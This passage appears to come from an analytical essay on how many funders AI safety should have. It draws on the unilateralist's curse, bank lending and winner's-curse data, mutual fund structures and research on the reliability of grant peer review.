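| 3 | 842 | 27 | 86 | 8.1 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 877 | 34 | 35 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 891 | 41 | 14 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 896 | 47 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 0.94 |

Five funders back 99% of the good projects and 41% of the bad ones. A sixth funder would add slightly more bad projects than good, so it is not worth having if a bad project does at least about 0.94 times as much harm as a good one does good.

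The gain runs out faster than the harm because each funder takes 60% of the remaining good projects but only 10% of the remaining bad ones. The second funder chooses from 450 rejected proposals, of which 80% are good. The sixth chooses from 68, of which only 9 are good, so it approves about as many bad projects as good ones even though its judgement is no worse than the other funders'.

Each additional funder also has to read more proposals for each good project it adds. The second funder reads about two, and the sixth reads about twelve. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best number of evaluating units falls as evaluation becomes more expensive, and Muehlhauser complained that AI safety has too few people to evaluate grants.

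The table also shows that one independent judge is the best number only when H is between 24 and 54. Below that range a second funder helps, and above it even one funder does more harm than good, so the field would be better off funding nothing until somebody judged more carefully. A sole funder that required two independent approvals could keep making useful grants until H reached 324. The stronger argument for concentration is therefore that one funder can check more carefully than several would. If errors are normally distributed, a single funder could match the record of two by making errors 18% smaller than theirs, or the record of five by making errors 40% smaller.

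### Rarer and worse projects

Whether another funder is worth adding depends on how common bad projects are, multiplied by how much harm they do. If only 1% of proposals are bad, every break-even figure in the table rises elevenfold, and a sixth funder is worth adding as long as H is below 10. If half are bad, the second funder breaks even at H = 2.7 and the fourth at H = 0.5.

Sah and Stiglitz suspected that most business ideas are unprofitable, and that the worst lose far more than the best earn. They still thought the conditions that favour polyarchy were more plausible. But a firm that launches a bad product mostly loses its own money. They note elsewhere that the case for hierarchy may be stronger when one organisation's decisions affect others' projects. A reckless AI safety project could have that effect.

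Using an average harm also obscures the case that worries people most. Suppose the 1,000 proposals are joined by a single potentially disastrous one, which each funder would approve only 1% of the time, and an ordinary bad project does as much harm as a good one does good. A second funder raises the chance of disaster from 1% to almost 2%. A third and a fourth each add nearly another percentage point, while fewer good projects remain neglected. If the disaster is 1,000 times as bad as a good project is good, four funders are best. If it is 10,000 times as bad, two are best. Above about 21,000 times, the field should have only one, and above 53,000 times it should have none who judge this way.

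Few people could say whether a particular AI safety project belongs near 1,000 or near 50,000 on that scale, so the calculation can't settle the right number of funders. People who disagree about that number would have to disagree about where projects fall on the scale. The same arithmetic favours having more funders when a rare project has enormous value that most funders fail to recognise, since each extra funder is another chance that somebody backs it.

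MathiasKB accepted much of this. He called the curse a great argument for keeping funding centralized in many areas, and proposed trying other kinds of grantmaking outside the hazardous areas. Another commenter wanted more grantmakers for causes such as global health and farmed animal welfare, but not for AI safety or biosecurity.

### Funders who make the same mistakes

MathiasKB's original complaint was that grantmakers resemble each other, living in the same places and relying on the same signals, such as an impressive background or a friend's recommendation. He compared them to anti-virus programs. If two programs each catch 90% of viruses, together they catch 99% when their failures are unrelated, but still only 90% when they miss the same viruses.

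*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) adds correlated errors to Sah and Stiglitz's model. Each judge's score for a project has a part shared by all the judges and a part specific to that judge. The correlation is the fraction of the score's variance that comes from the shared part, and it can differ between good and bad projects. The table applies the extended model to five funders from the example.

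| Correlation between the funders' errors | Good projects backed | Bad projects backed | Harm at which five funders are no better than one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 41% | 11 |
| 0.5 for all projects | 90% | 29% | 14 |
| 0.5 for good projects only | 90% | 41% | 9 |
| 0.5 for bad projects only | 99% | 29% | 18 |
| Perfect | 60% | 10% | no difference |

Correlation between funders' judgments weakens both the curse and the benefit of having more funders, because they tend to overlook the same good projects. At a correlation of 0.5, both effects are smaller, but the balance between them hardly changes.

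MathiasKB mainly complains about how funders treat good projects, since he thinks the shared signals cause them all to miss the same talented outsiders. If he is right, and funders' errors about bad projects are less alike, AI safety is closer to the third row, where new funders of the usual kind add most of the risk and less of the benefit. Funders might instead share an error about bad projects. They might all underestimate, for example, how much some kind of research speeds up AI development. A new funder would then add less risk, but only because existing funders were already making the same mistake.

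One can also ask how many truly separate decisions a group makes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula from survey statistics. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, they contain as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. However large n becomes, the result never exceeds 1/r. Kohli tested nine language models from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Li and Hai, with 28 language models and other tasks, also found that models from different families shared many of their errors.

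Grantmakers are not language models, and nobody seems to have measured how much grantmakers' errors overlap. Kohli's formula also describes what a group gains by averaging its judgements, not what happens when any one member can approve a project. The second row of the table can be compared directly. The five correlated funders back as many good projects as 2.5 independent funders would, and as many bad projects as 3.3 would. Counting correlated funders as if they were independent therefore overstates both their benefit and their danger.

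Adding grantmakers makes the curse worse, so one commenter on the forum post suggested that existing funders could instead recruit people from different countries and academic backgrounds, whose blind spots would differ. Each funder could still decide how many of them had to agree.

### Funders with different standards

So far we have assumed that every funder is equally careful. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) gives the formula for a polyarchy whose two members have different standards. The chance that both refuse a project is one member's chance of refusing it multiplied by the other's. A strict member therefore does not restrain a lax one, and the pair is more likely to approve a project than the lax member alone.

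Suppose the second funder in the example is lax, approving 90% of good projects and half of bad ones. Together, the two funders back 96% of good projects and 55% of bad ones. The second funder is then worth having only if H is below about 7, compared with 24 if it judged projects like the first. If it is instead very strict, approving 30% of good projects and 1% of bad ones, the two funders back 72% of good projects and 11% of bad ones, and the second is worth having if H is below 120. So a donor who wants to start a new fund in a hazardous field can learn more from how that fund will judge proposals than from how many funds already exist.

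Funders may also change their standards in response to each other. Sah and Stiglitz analyse firms that know some of their proposals are another firm's rejects but can't tell which. In their example, such firms apply a stricter standard than the levels of a hierarchy do. Similarly, agents who allow for the unilateralist's curse become more cautious as their number grows.

But the bar may still be too low. Sah and Stiglitz point out that firms which each maximise their own returns will generally choose a different bar from the one that is best for everybody. A funder can set its bar too low by counting every good project it backs as its own achievement. Another funder would have backed some of those projects anyway, while the bad projects are more likely to have depended on that funder's money. A funder that considers only the difference its money makes will therefore be stricter than one that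 counts its successes.

### Fixed budgets

In the example, five funders together make about 930 grants, while a single funder makes 550, so the five need far more money. If they have to split the original budget, they must be choosier, and the result can reverse.

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, study this for employers filling a fixed number of jobs. In a monoculture, all the employers rely on one shared estimate of each applicant. In a polyculture, each employer makes its own, and an applicant gets a job if their highest estimate clears the bar. As in the unilateralist's curse, one overestimate can be enough. But because everyone has several chances at a high estimate, the bar has to rise until the number of successful applicants matches the number of jobs. A weak applicant may get one lucky estimate, but a strong applicant's best estimate will usually be higher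 still. With enough employers, nearly all the jobs go to the strongest applicants, even if each employer judges badly.

In the funding example, if errors are normally distributed, five funders who can together afford 550 grants would each raise their bar until they approved only 17% of the good projects and 0.6% of the bad. Together they would fund about 547 good projects and 3 bad ones, compared with 540 and 10 for the single funder. Splitting a budget can therefore reduce both kinds of error.

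This depends on very large misjudgements being rare. If errors have heavier tails, the highest estimate may reflect luck more than quality. It also depends on a shortage of money, which the donations expected from the owners of Anthropic and OpenAI would ease. A new funder that brings its own money and can't find enough good projects to spend it on has no reason to raise its bar. The earlier table describes that situation better.

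### Applicants who stop after a refusal

All of these calculations assume that a rejected project applies to the next funder. If every applicant gives up after one refusal, five funders back the same 60% of good projects and 10% of bad ones as a single funder, so both the curse and the benefit of having several funders disappear. If half the applicants give up after each refusal, five funders back 75% of the good projects and 18% of the bad.

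Persistence may also vary with the project. Capable people often have other job offers and may take one after a single refusal, while someone very confident in a bad idea may apply to every funder. In the extreme case, where only the people with bad projects keep trying, five funders back 60% of the good projects and 41% of the bad, so the extra four add only bad projects. Peng and Garg likewise find that sending more applications helps an applicant only when evaluators judge independently, and that employers then find it harder to tell a strong applicant from a persistent one.

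The number of funders may also affect which projects people propose. In the example, a good project is six times as likely as a bad one to win support when there is one funder, but only 2.4 times as likely when there are five. Sah and Stiglitz model inventors who choose what to work on partly by its chance of acceptance. If acceptance is their only reward, a polyarchy gives them less reason than a hierarchy to prefer good projects. If they also gain something from rejected proposals, such as a salary during development, the polyarchy can attract the better pool of proposals, as long as its members are strict and judge well.

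## Evidence from banks and investment funds

The approval rates in the previous section are invented. To measure real ones, we would need a list of every proposal a funder considered, including the ones it refused, and some way to tell how each turned out or would have turned out. Funders seldom have either. Csaszar (2012) notes in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* that organisations in general rarely keep track of the projects they considered and dropped.

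A bank makes many similar loans and learns within a few years which borrowers failed to repay. US mutual funds must disclose the stocks they hold, so a researcher can see which stocks a manager bought, which ones the manager passed over, and how both groups performed afterwards.

### Borrowers who try another bank

A borrower turned down by one bank can apply to another, much as a researcher turned down by Coefficient Giving can apply to SFF. Broecker (1990), in *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition*, modelled banks that each run their own imperfect test on applicants. The more banks there are, the more applicants pass at least one test, so the average quality of borrowers falls.

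Shaffer (1997), in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, derived a formula for the resulting losses and looked for them in American data. In the model, applicants approach banks in random order until one lends to them or all have refused, and no bank can tell who has been refused elsewhere. The table shows the formula's results for 100 good and 100 bad borrowers when each bank judges 90% of each kind correctly.

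| Number of banks | Good borrowers who get a loan | Bad borrowers who get a loan | Share of loans that go to bad borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 99 | 19 | 16% |
| 5 | 100 | 41 | 29% |
| 20 | 100 | 88 | 47% |

This is Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, with loans in place of projects. Unlike funders, though, banks charge interest. Broecker found that a bank can improve the quality of its borrowers by charging slightly less than its rivals, presumably because borrowers who pass several banks' tests take the cheapest offer. A funder that applicants prefer, because its grants are larger or its answers quicker, may have a similar advantage. The less popular funders would then see weaker applicants than they would if applicants approached funders in random order.

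### The backlog that meets a new lender

Each year some applicants are rejected by every bank. When a new bank opens, people rejected in earlier years can apply to it along with the current applicants. This backlog has a smaller share of good applicants than the ordinary pool, because if banks judge applicants with 90% accuracy, each rejection divides the ratio of good to bad applicants by nine. The size of the backlog depends on how long people keep applying.

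To test this, Shaffer used 475,027 quarterly records of US commercial banks from 1986 to 1995 and measured the share of loans that each bank wrote off, or gave up on collecting. Banks in their first year wrote off about 60% less than usual, probably because loans take time to go bad. In years three to six they wrote off about double the usual rate. The excess was still around 40% to 55% in years seven to nine. In the tenth year, Shaffer could no longer clearly distinguish them from mature banks.

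The backlog is only one possible explanation. New bankers might simply be learning the job, though Shaffer thinks this unlikely because US regulators require new banks to start with experienced people in key positions. A new bank's loans are also all young, so if loans tend to fail a few years after they are made, its write-offs would rise temporarily even with ordinary applicants. Age also explains little of the variation in banks' losses. Shaffer's statistical model, which includes the bank's age, its volume of loans and the date, accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in write-offs.

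Italian deregulation made a second test possible. Italy relaxed its limits on new bank branches in the late 1980s and abolished them in 1990, and a severe recession then exposed the bad loans. *Bad Loans and Entry in Local Credit Markets* (Bofondi and Gobbi, 2003) compared the default rates of 729 banks across 95 provinces. The table gives the rates the paper's model predicts.

| Type of lender in a province | Predicted default rate |
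|---|---|
| Established, large market share, local branch | 2.4% |
| New, local branch | 3.2% |
| Established, large market share, no local branch | 5.0% |
| New, no local branch | 10.0% |

Newcomers did worse, but mainly when they lent from a distance. Bofondi and Gobbi think distant lenders know less about local conditions and face a stronger winner's curse, since someone who applies to a faraway bank has probably been refused by nearby ones. A new funder whose staff already know the people in AI safety might therefore avoid much of the newcomer's disadvantage. Traversa and Vuillemey, in *Entry in banking markets*, found that American banks seem to seek this familiarity. Between 1981 and 2016, they tended to expand into counties with industries like those they already served.

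A new funder may face a backlog too. In the previous section's example, two funders see 1,000 proposals a year and leave 144 good projects and 81 bad ones unfunded. Suppose a third funder opens after four such years, and all the unfunded applicants still want a grant. Normally about 3% of its grants would go to bad projects, but the backlog raises that to about 6% in its first year. The backlog also lets it fund 346 good projects that the other two missed. A high failure rate in the early years is therefore weak evidence that a new funder should not exist.

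The real backlog is probably smaller than this, since researchers take other jobs and some ideas go out of date. A funder can also avoid part of it by seeking out grantees itself, as Muehlhauser's team at Coefficient does when it finds founders for new organisations.

### Older banks in crowded cities

Shaffer's other test left out new banks. It covered 2,864 banks that were more than five years old in 1990, each operating in only one of over 300 metropolitan areas. Banks wrote off more in areas with more banks, even after Shaffer allowed for local education and employment.

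The effect of each additional bank shrank as the number of banks grew. Going from five banks to six was associated with a rise in the write-off rate of 0.027 percentage points, and going from nine to ten with a rise of 0.016. These effects are small compared with the average bank's write-off rate, which Shaffer's figures imply was about 1% of loans. But the number of banks in an area ranged from 4 to 311, and the estimated difference across that range is about 0.65 percentage points, or roughly two-thirds of the average rate.

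Bofondi and Gobbi likewise predicted default rates more than 25% higher in Italian provinces with many banks than in those with few. They also describe a 1993 model by Riordan in which banks become stricter when they face more competitors, but defaults can still rise. Banks may therefore allow for the winner's curse and still lose more, so these results don't prove that they ignore it.

Another of Bofondi and Gobbi's results complicates the case for concentration. They also measured how concentrated lending was, using squared market shares, as the effective number of funders does. With the number of banks held constant, default rates were higher where a few banks did most of the lending. This may be because earlier regulation protected the weaker markets from competition, or because banks with little competition screened carelessly. The data don't show which explanation is right, but a field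 could in principle have both a dominant funder that has grown careless and a dozen small ones that fund the projects it rejects.

### One check for all the banks

When Shaffer separated the loans by type, the number of banks had a clear effect on write-offs of commercial loans but not of consumer loans. One possible reason is that consumer lenders all consulted the same few credit bureaus. The bureaus were a shared screen, a check or source of information that everyone uses before deciding. If the banks also apply the same standard, their errors are perfectly correlated and the number of banks has no effect.

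The loan data support this explanation only weakly. Shaffer's estimate for consumer loans is about as large as the one for commercial loans, or larger, depending on the version of the model, but it is so imprecise that it could easily be due to chance. In addition, credit card companies lent nationwide, so the number of banks in one city was a poor measure of how many lenders an applicant could try.

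The theoretical argument for a shared screen is stronger. Suppose 100 good and 100 bad borrowers seek loans. If 20 banks screen them separately, each with 90% accuracy, 47% of loans go to bad borrowers. If all 20 banks instead rely on one common check that is right only 53% of the time, it approves 53 of the good borrowers and 47 of the bad ones, so the share of bad loans is the same.

Lending systems with the same loss rate can produce different total value. The separate banks make 188 loans, while the shared check allows only 100, with the same mix of good and bad borrowers. If the average loan is worth making, the separate banks produce almost twice as much value. The shared check also leaves 47 good borrowers without a loan.

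Shaffer therefore asked how accurate a shared check must be to match the 20 banks' profits. If 80% of applicants are good and bad ones repay half of what they borrow, 53.5% accuracy is enough, because the separate banks lose nearly everything they earn. If 90% are good and bad ones repay 80%, the shared check has to be 89.7% accurate, almost as accurate as each bank's own check. Shaffer concluded that banks should want a shared check more in a recession, when defaults are common. By the same reasoning, funders gain most from a shared check where bad projects are common or do a lot of harm.

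### When lenders had to share their records

Several countries have tried something like this by requiring lenders to report to a credit registry. De Haas, Millone and Bos (2020), in *Information Sharing in a Competitive Microcredit Market*, studied Bosnia and Herzegovina, where lenders could not see what applicants owed other lenders until a registry became compulsory in July 2009. They had the records of one microlender, EKI, including the applications it rejected and its reasons.

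EKI's rejection rate rose from 8.8% to 16.4%, and its loan officers increasingly cited information from public sources, such as debts to other lenders, as the reason. The probability of default fell by about 2 percentage points for returning borrowers and 2.8 points for new ones. Because the registry started during the financial crisis, de Haas and colleagues repeated the analysis as if it had started a few months earlier, and the results disappeared.

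According to VoxEU's *Bank lending and the sharing of borrower Information*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, the lender's return rose from 11 to 14 cents in present value per dollar lent, but it lent 49.7% less, which implies that its total gain fell by about 36%. This figure may understate the longer-term benefit, since borrowers who repaid went on to get larger and cheaper loans, and the researchers expected lending to grow again as the market improved.

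Other studies found fewer defaults without such an obvious drawback. *Credit Information Systems in Less Developed Countries* (2007) found that overdue loans at a Guatemalan lender fell by about two percentage points as its branches began using a credit information system. Briglevics, Karapetyan and colleagues (2023) found that household defaults fell in Hungary after it made sharing credit information compulsory in 2012, and concluded that total welfare rose. Jappelli and Pagano's *Information Sharing, Lending and Defaults* compared countries and found more lending and fewer defaults where lenders shared information, though those countries may also differ in other ways.

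Only part of this benefit would carry over to grants. A registry discourages people from borrowing from several lenders at once, and it gives them a reason to repay, because a default damages their reputation with every lender. Grantees don't have to repay anything, so these effects wouldn't apply to them. Funders would still get better at screening applicants they don't know, and in Bosnia the default rate did fall most among new borrowers.

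### More banks and faster growth

Shaffer also found evidence for having more lenders. Household income grew faster during the 1980s in metropolitan areas with more banks, even after Shaffer controlled for population and education. For an area with five banks, one more bank was associated with an extra 0.62 to 0.72 percentage points of growth over the decade, when average growth was about 2.6%.

Shaffer can't establish the cause of either pattern. Competition between banks may have lowered interest rates and encouraged investment, or banks may have opened where they expected growth. Shaffer cites earlier research that found, at the state level, that faster growth went with lower write-offs. Small businesses may not have shared in the benefits of competition. New and small American firms could get loans more easily and cheaply where banking was concentrated. *Screening, Bidding, and the Loan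 Market Tightness*, a theoretical paper, proposes that this is because additional banks can make the winner's curse so severe that fewer banks screen applicants and compete for them.

Still, more write-offs and faster growth can go together. A lender loses money if a business fails, but receives only the agreed repayment however successful the business becomes. Shaffer points out that if riskier borrowers' projects are more variable without being worse on average, lending to them can benefit society even when the banks lose money. Grants for unusual research may be similar, in which case a funder that judged itself only by its share of failed projects would make too few of them.

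### Consensus and independence in mutual funds

Csaszar tested Sah and Stiglitz's theory more directly, with 153,457 decisions to buy stocks that 609 American mutual funds made between late 2004 and early 2007. The research company Morningstar publishes descriptions of how funds are run. From these, Csaszar identified 324 funds with a single manager, 233 whose managers decided by consensus, and 52 whose managers each bought stocks independently. (Where a description named several managers but did not explain how they worked together, Csaszar assumed consensus.)

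A fund made an error of commission if it bought a stock that then performed worse than the average of the stocks it could have bought, and an error of omission if it passed over one that performed better. To make funds comparable, Csaszar measured each one against 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the same stocks. A score of zero in the table means the fund did as well as random selection, and a higher score means more error.

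| How the fund decides | Stocks bought per quarter | Omission score | Commission score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers must agree | 15.9 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| One manager | 15.3 | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| Each manager decides alone | 26.1 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Funds with independent managers bought more stocks than consensus funds, made more errors of commission and made fewer errors of omission, as the theory predicts. (Csaszar puts the difference in purchases at 30% to 50% after adjusting for the size and type of fund, but the regression coefficients imply 72% to 91%.) Funds with one manager fell between the two on both kinds of error, though Csaszar could not statistically distinguish them from consensus funds.

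The differences in error are small, at about 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations, and the omission and commission scores add up to roughly zero for every kind of fund. No structure picked stocks better than chance overall. Each made fewer errors of one kind and more of the other, so the study can't show which structure is best when the judges have some skill. The funds also chose their own structures, and hardly any switched during the period, so something else about them could explain the results.

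In Csaszar's study of investment funds, decision-making structure affected what the funds bought but had no measurable effect on their selling errors. Fund managers told Csaszar that they thought carefully about purchases, whereas sales were often semi-automatic responses to price limits, taxes or the need for cash. If this is why, requiring a second approval changes results only when the second person considers the decision carefully.

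### Where grants differ

Shaffer's evidence on write-offs comes from areas with at least four banks, so it doesn't directly show the effect of moving from one funder to two. It is more relevant to adding a small fund to a field that already has several. It suggests a modest increase in failures in that case, but gives no reason to think that they outweigh the extra good projects.

Even with their own money at stake, German banks lent too much out of overoptimism and later wrote off unusually large amounts, according to *The Winner's Curse* (Kick, Pausch and Ruprecht, 2015). Banks also get much better feedback than funders do, yet new American banks still took about nine years to bring their write-offs close to normal. With less feedback, a funder could stay too lenient or too strict for longer.

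The largest difference is who bears the harm. A bank's loss on a loan is limited to the amount it lent plus the cost of trying to recover it, and a write-off records most of that loss. If a $50,000 grant leads to the publication of a dangerous method, the damage to other people could be thousands of times larger than the grant, but the funder's accounts would still record only $50,000.

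## What a large funder gains in assessing and coordinating grants

A large central funder may be useful even in a field with no hazardous projects. It may choose better among ordinary proposals if it has many staff, and it doesn't have to guess what a rival will pay for if it has no rival of its own size. These benefits are separate, since a field could have several large funders or a single small one, but people who argue for concentration often treat them as one.

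### What seventy people can do

In summer 2026, Manifund counted about 70 people working on AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, 13 at Longview, and one each at BlueDot, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes small grants to individuals and new projects.

A staff of 70 can divide up the field, so that whoever follows a topic sees most of the proposals on it and can compare them. The staff can also build up a record of past grants. Coefficient listed 226 AI safety grants for 2025, and if staff follow up on them, they can compare what each applicant promised with what happened. People who know the applicants may speak more frankly to a grantmaker they have dealt with for years. A single organisation can also apply the same standard to every proposal, so that a proposal's chances depend less on who reads it.

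The table divides each funder's expected giving for 2026 by its staff.

| Funder | Staff on AI safety grants | Expected giving per person |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 70 | $14 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | 13 | $15 million |
| Macroscopic | 8 | $13 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 8 | $8 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2 or 3 | $83–125 million |
| Lightcone Commons | 2 | $23 million |
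| Schmidt Sciences | 2 | $10 million |

Coefficient has about as much money per staff member as Longview and Macroscopic, so its size doesn't give it more staff time to assess each dollar. (SFF's figure leaves out the part-time recommenders who do most of its assessing.) But Coefficient's grants are large, and it makes 226 a year, only about three per current staff member, which leaves time to investigate each one.

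A large funder can also have several staff members judge the same proposal. In the earlier example with 1,000 proposals, a single funder matched five funders if its errors were 40% smaller than theirs. Averaging the scores of independent readers divides the typical error by the square root of their number, so three readers reduce it by 42%. One funder with three readers would do slightly better than five funders with one reader each. But it would need 3,000 readings, compared with about 1,900 for the five funders, because each of the five reads only what the others have refused.

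Averaging several readers' assessments helps less when their errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.4, it reduces the typical error by at most 37%, however many people read the proposal. Colleagues who talk every day may well share more mistakes than separate funders do.

### How far reviewers agree

Nobody has published a test of how consistently AI safety grantmakers judge proposals. But government research funders have studied their own reviewers for decades, mostly by measuring reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications. Reliability ranges from 0, when the variation comes only from reviewers and chance, to 1, when it comes only from the applications.

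The largest recent study is by Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, who collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of between 0.18 and 0.29 at the funders whose figures they compared. With r as the reliability of one score, the average of k scores has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The Norwegian funders typically used three to five reviewers per application, which raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, which researchers commonly call good, they would need 8 to 14. A funder with one grantmaker can't use that many reviewers, and even Coefficient could do so only for its biggest decisions.

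Hesselberg and colleagues found, contrary to their expectation, that hand-picked experts disagreed about 15% more than general panel members. Hiring specialists may therefore not produce consistent scores, though experts who notice different problems may still make better decisions together. In-depth reviews reduced disagreement by about 6%. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable differences between reviewers, so a funder that trained its staff to be equally strict would gain little consistency.

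An earlier American experiment had a more discouraging result. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues asked 43 reviewers to score 25 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already funded, and found no agreement between reviewers. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Pier says that each reviewer was consistent, but that different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

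Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed why this result doesn't mean that reviewers judge at random. All 25 proposals had already won funding, so they differed little in quality, and reviewers' errors easily hide small differences. When they used the full range of applications to the NIH and to a biology institute, reliability was above 0.6. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of a European Union research programme, also found very high agreement, even among reviewers' independent scores.

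A field worried about harmful grants needs reviewers who can recognise bad proposals more than it needs reviewers who can rank good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether the poorer applications deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time on the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap comes from the scoring scale, because one reviewer can rate a proposal fair and another rate it deficient while both agree that it should not be funded.

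Discussion creates a common standard only among the people who take part. Carnes and Pier (2017) reported in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* that after panel members talked, agreement within panels rose from 0.08 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement between panels discussing the same proposals was −0.05, no better than chance. A single funder's decisions may therefore look consistent because its staff have talked each other into a shared view, even though another team with the same files would have reached a different one.

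### What the scores predict

Consistent scores are useful only if the high-scoring projects turn out better. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested this on more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports their finding that when a grant's score was one standard deviation worse, its citations were typically 15% lower, its follow-up patents 14% lower and its count of high-impact papers 19% lower. This held after they controlled for the applicants' publications, past grants and institutions, so the reviewers had learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV.

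*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang et al., 2016) re-analysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20%, because the NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. In a random pair of a more productive and a less productive grant, the more productive one had the better score only 54% of the time. Scores in the top 2% did predict more citations, but even among grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

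Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that panels can identify the very best proposals and the weak ones, but can't rank the good proposals in between. Funders usually have to set the cutoff among those. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes an Australian analysis that recalculated the results with different random draws of reviewers. Of 620 funded grants, 59% would have gone unfunded in some draws, and only 9% of all 2,705 applications were funded in every draw.

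This weakens the case for relying on one large funder's judgement of proposals near its cut-off. If those proposals are about equally good, a second funder that supports the ones narrowly rejected will get projects of similar quality. The NIH's heart and lung institute used extra money from the 2009 US stimulus to fund 165 projects that would normally have fallen below its cut-off. Wang reports that their citations per dollar were statistically indistinguishable from those of 458 projects above the cut-off.

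Wang's own experiment concerns proposals that one reviewer loves and the others reject. Some funders give each reviewer a "golden ticket", the right to fund one such proposal against the panel's wishes. An independent funder plays a similar role when it backs a project everyone else has refused. Wang tested the idea on 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected, using the reviewers' scores and the papers' later citations. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers each year, choosing those with the highest average score would have given a mean citation rank 7.75 percentile points higher than choosing those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. Choosing by one reviewer's enthusiasm did about as well as a lottery.

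So a lone supporter's enthusiasm seems to add little information to the panel's average. But a funder can interview the applicant and check references, whereas a conference reviewer mostly reads a paper. Wang also measured average citation rank, which gives little extra weight to a rare paper that transforms a field. Such rare successes are the usual reason for backing unpopular ideas. Citations also don't measure whether a project did harm.

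Staff who know a field well may handle disagreement among reviewers better than a scoring formula. At ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds energy research, programme directors choose projects after seeing the reviews. Wang cites a study that found they favoured proposals that divided the reviewers, and that this did not significantly worsen short-term results. Coefficient's investigators have similar discretion, so this study is more relevant to them than the NIH evidence.

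### Experience and written rules

In June 2025, the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a detailed criticism of how AI safety funders use that discretion. He looked up the staff of Coefficient, Longview, Macroscopic, LTFF and SFF, and found nobody in AI safety grantmaking who had been a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. One Longview grantmaker had run nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation for a decade, but also worked on nuclear security at Longview.

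He also complained that the funders had few written scoring rules. He had spent five years helping counties award money for homelessness services, where independent judges scored each application against published criteria and the organisers averaged the scores. Coefficient told him it doubted his group's "political aptitudes", without saying how it had measured them. He had a personal stake in the argument, since several of these funders had refused his group money and the group had stopped operating. But he published the rejection emails so readers could judge for themselves.

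Both funders had some rules for assessing applications, but neither told applicants how to earn a higher score. Coefficient published six considerations for AI governance grants, including the applicant's track record and awareness of risks, and weighed them as a whole rather than by points. LTFF's managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold, most recently 2.9.

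The critic sent a draft to the five funders and asked some of their staff about written criteria. One grantmaker worried that applicants would chase the targets, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. An LTFF manager replied that no functional fund used formal criteria, and that LTFF deliberately employed people with different principles. A third person had come to think that cost-effectiveness was too difficult to estimate, so grantmakers had to rely on their best qualitative guesses. The critic answered that several mainstream foundations do publish scoring rules, that a rule can include the quality of meetings as well as their number, and that grantmakers can override a score if they explain why.

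The research on reviewers supports part of his proposal. NIH reviewers already score proposals on official criteria, but an experiment with 412 scientists and 48 proposals, half of them unfunded, found low agreement on every criterion. Hesselberg and colleagues recommend clearer criteria and more structured reviews, but expect only incremental improvements. The evidence is better for averaging the scores of several independent judges, as the counties did. Written rules might help more with transparency, since an applicant can dispute a low score for track record more easily than a general impression.

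A grantmaker from a traditional foundation would know how to run a fair process, but that experience would probably help less with predicting results. A homelessness funder can learn which of its methods work by counting how many people found housing. AI governance grants offer almost no such feedback, as the critic himself says, so the grantmaker would bring no record of which AI safety projects succeed.

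### When two funders like the same project

Suppose two funders have $1 million each. They share a favourite project, which needs $1 million and is worth 10 points to each of them. Each also has its own $1 million second choice, which it values at 8 points and the other funder values at 4. If both fund the favourite, the second million adds only 2 points. The table shows how one of the funders would value the result.

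| | The other funder pays for the favourite | The other funder pays for its own second choice |
|---|---|---|
| This funder pays for the favourite | 12 | 14 |
| This funder pays for its own second choice | 18 | 12 |

Each funder would prefer the other to pay for the project they both like best. If both hold back, it gets nothing, and if both pay, it gets twice what it needs. When they can't communicate, the stable outcome is for each to fund it 25% of the time. The project then goes unfunded 56% of the time and gets double funding 6% of the time, and each funder's expected score is 13.5 points.

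If they instead agree that each will give half their money to the favourite and half to their own second choice, each gets 16 points. A single funder with the full $2 million would pay for the favourite and its own second choice. Together, these grants are worth 18 points to that funder and 14 to someone with the other funder's values. The total is 32 either way. A single funder guarantees that the favourite gets paid for exactly once, but two funders can do the same by discussing their plans honestly.

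Donors to the same charity may find it hard to discuss their plans honestly. If one learns that another is willing to fill the charity's whole funding gap, they have a reason to give their own money elsewhere, so both have a reason to hide their plans. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes this problem from GiveWell's experience as a charity evaluator advising both Good Ventures and many smaller donors on the same charities.

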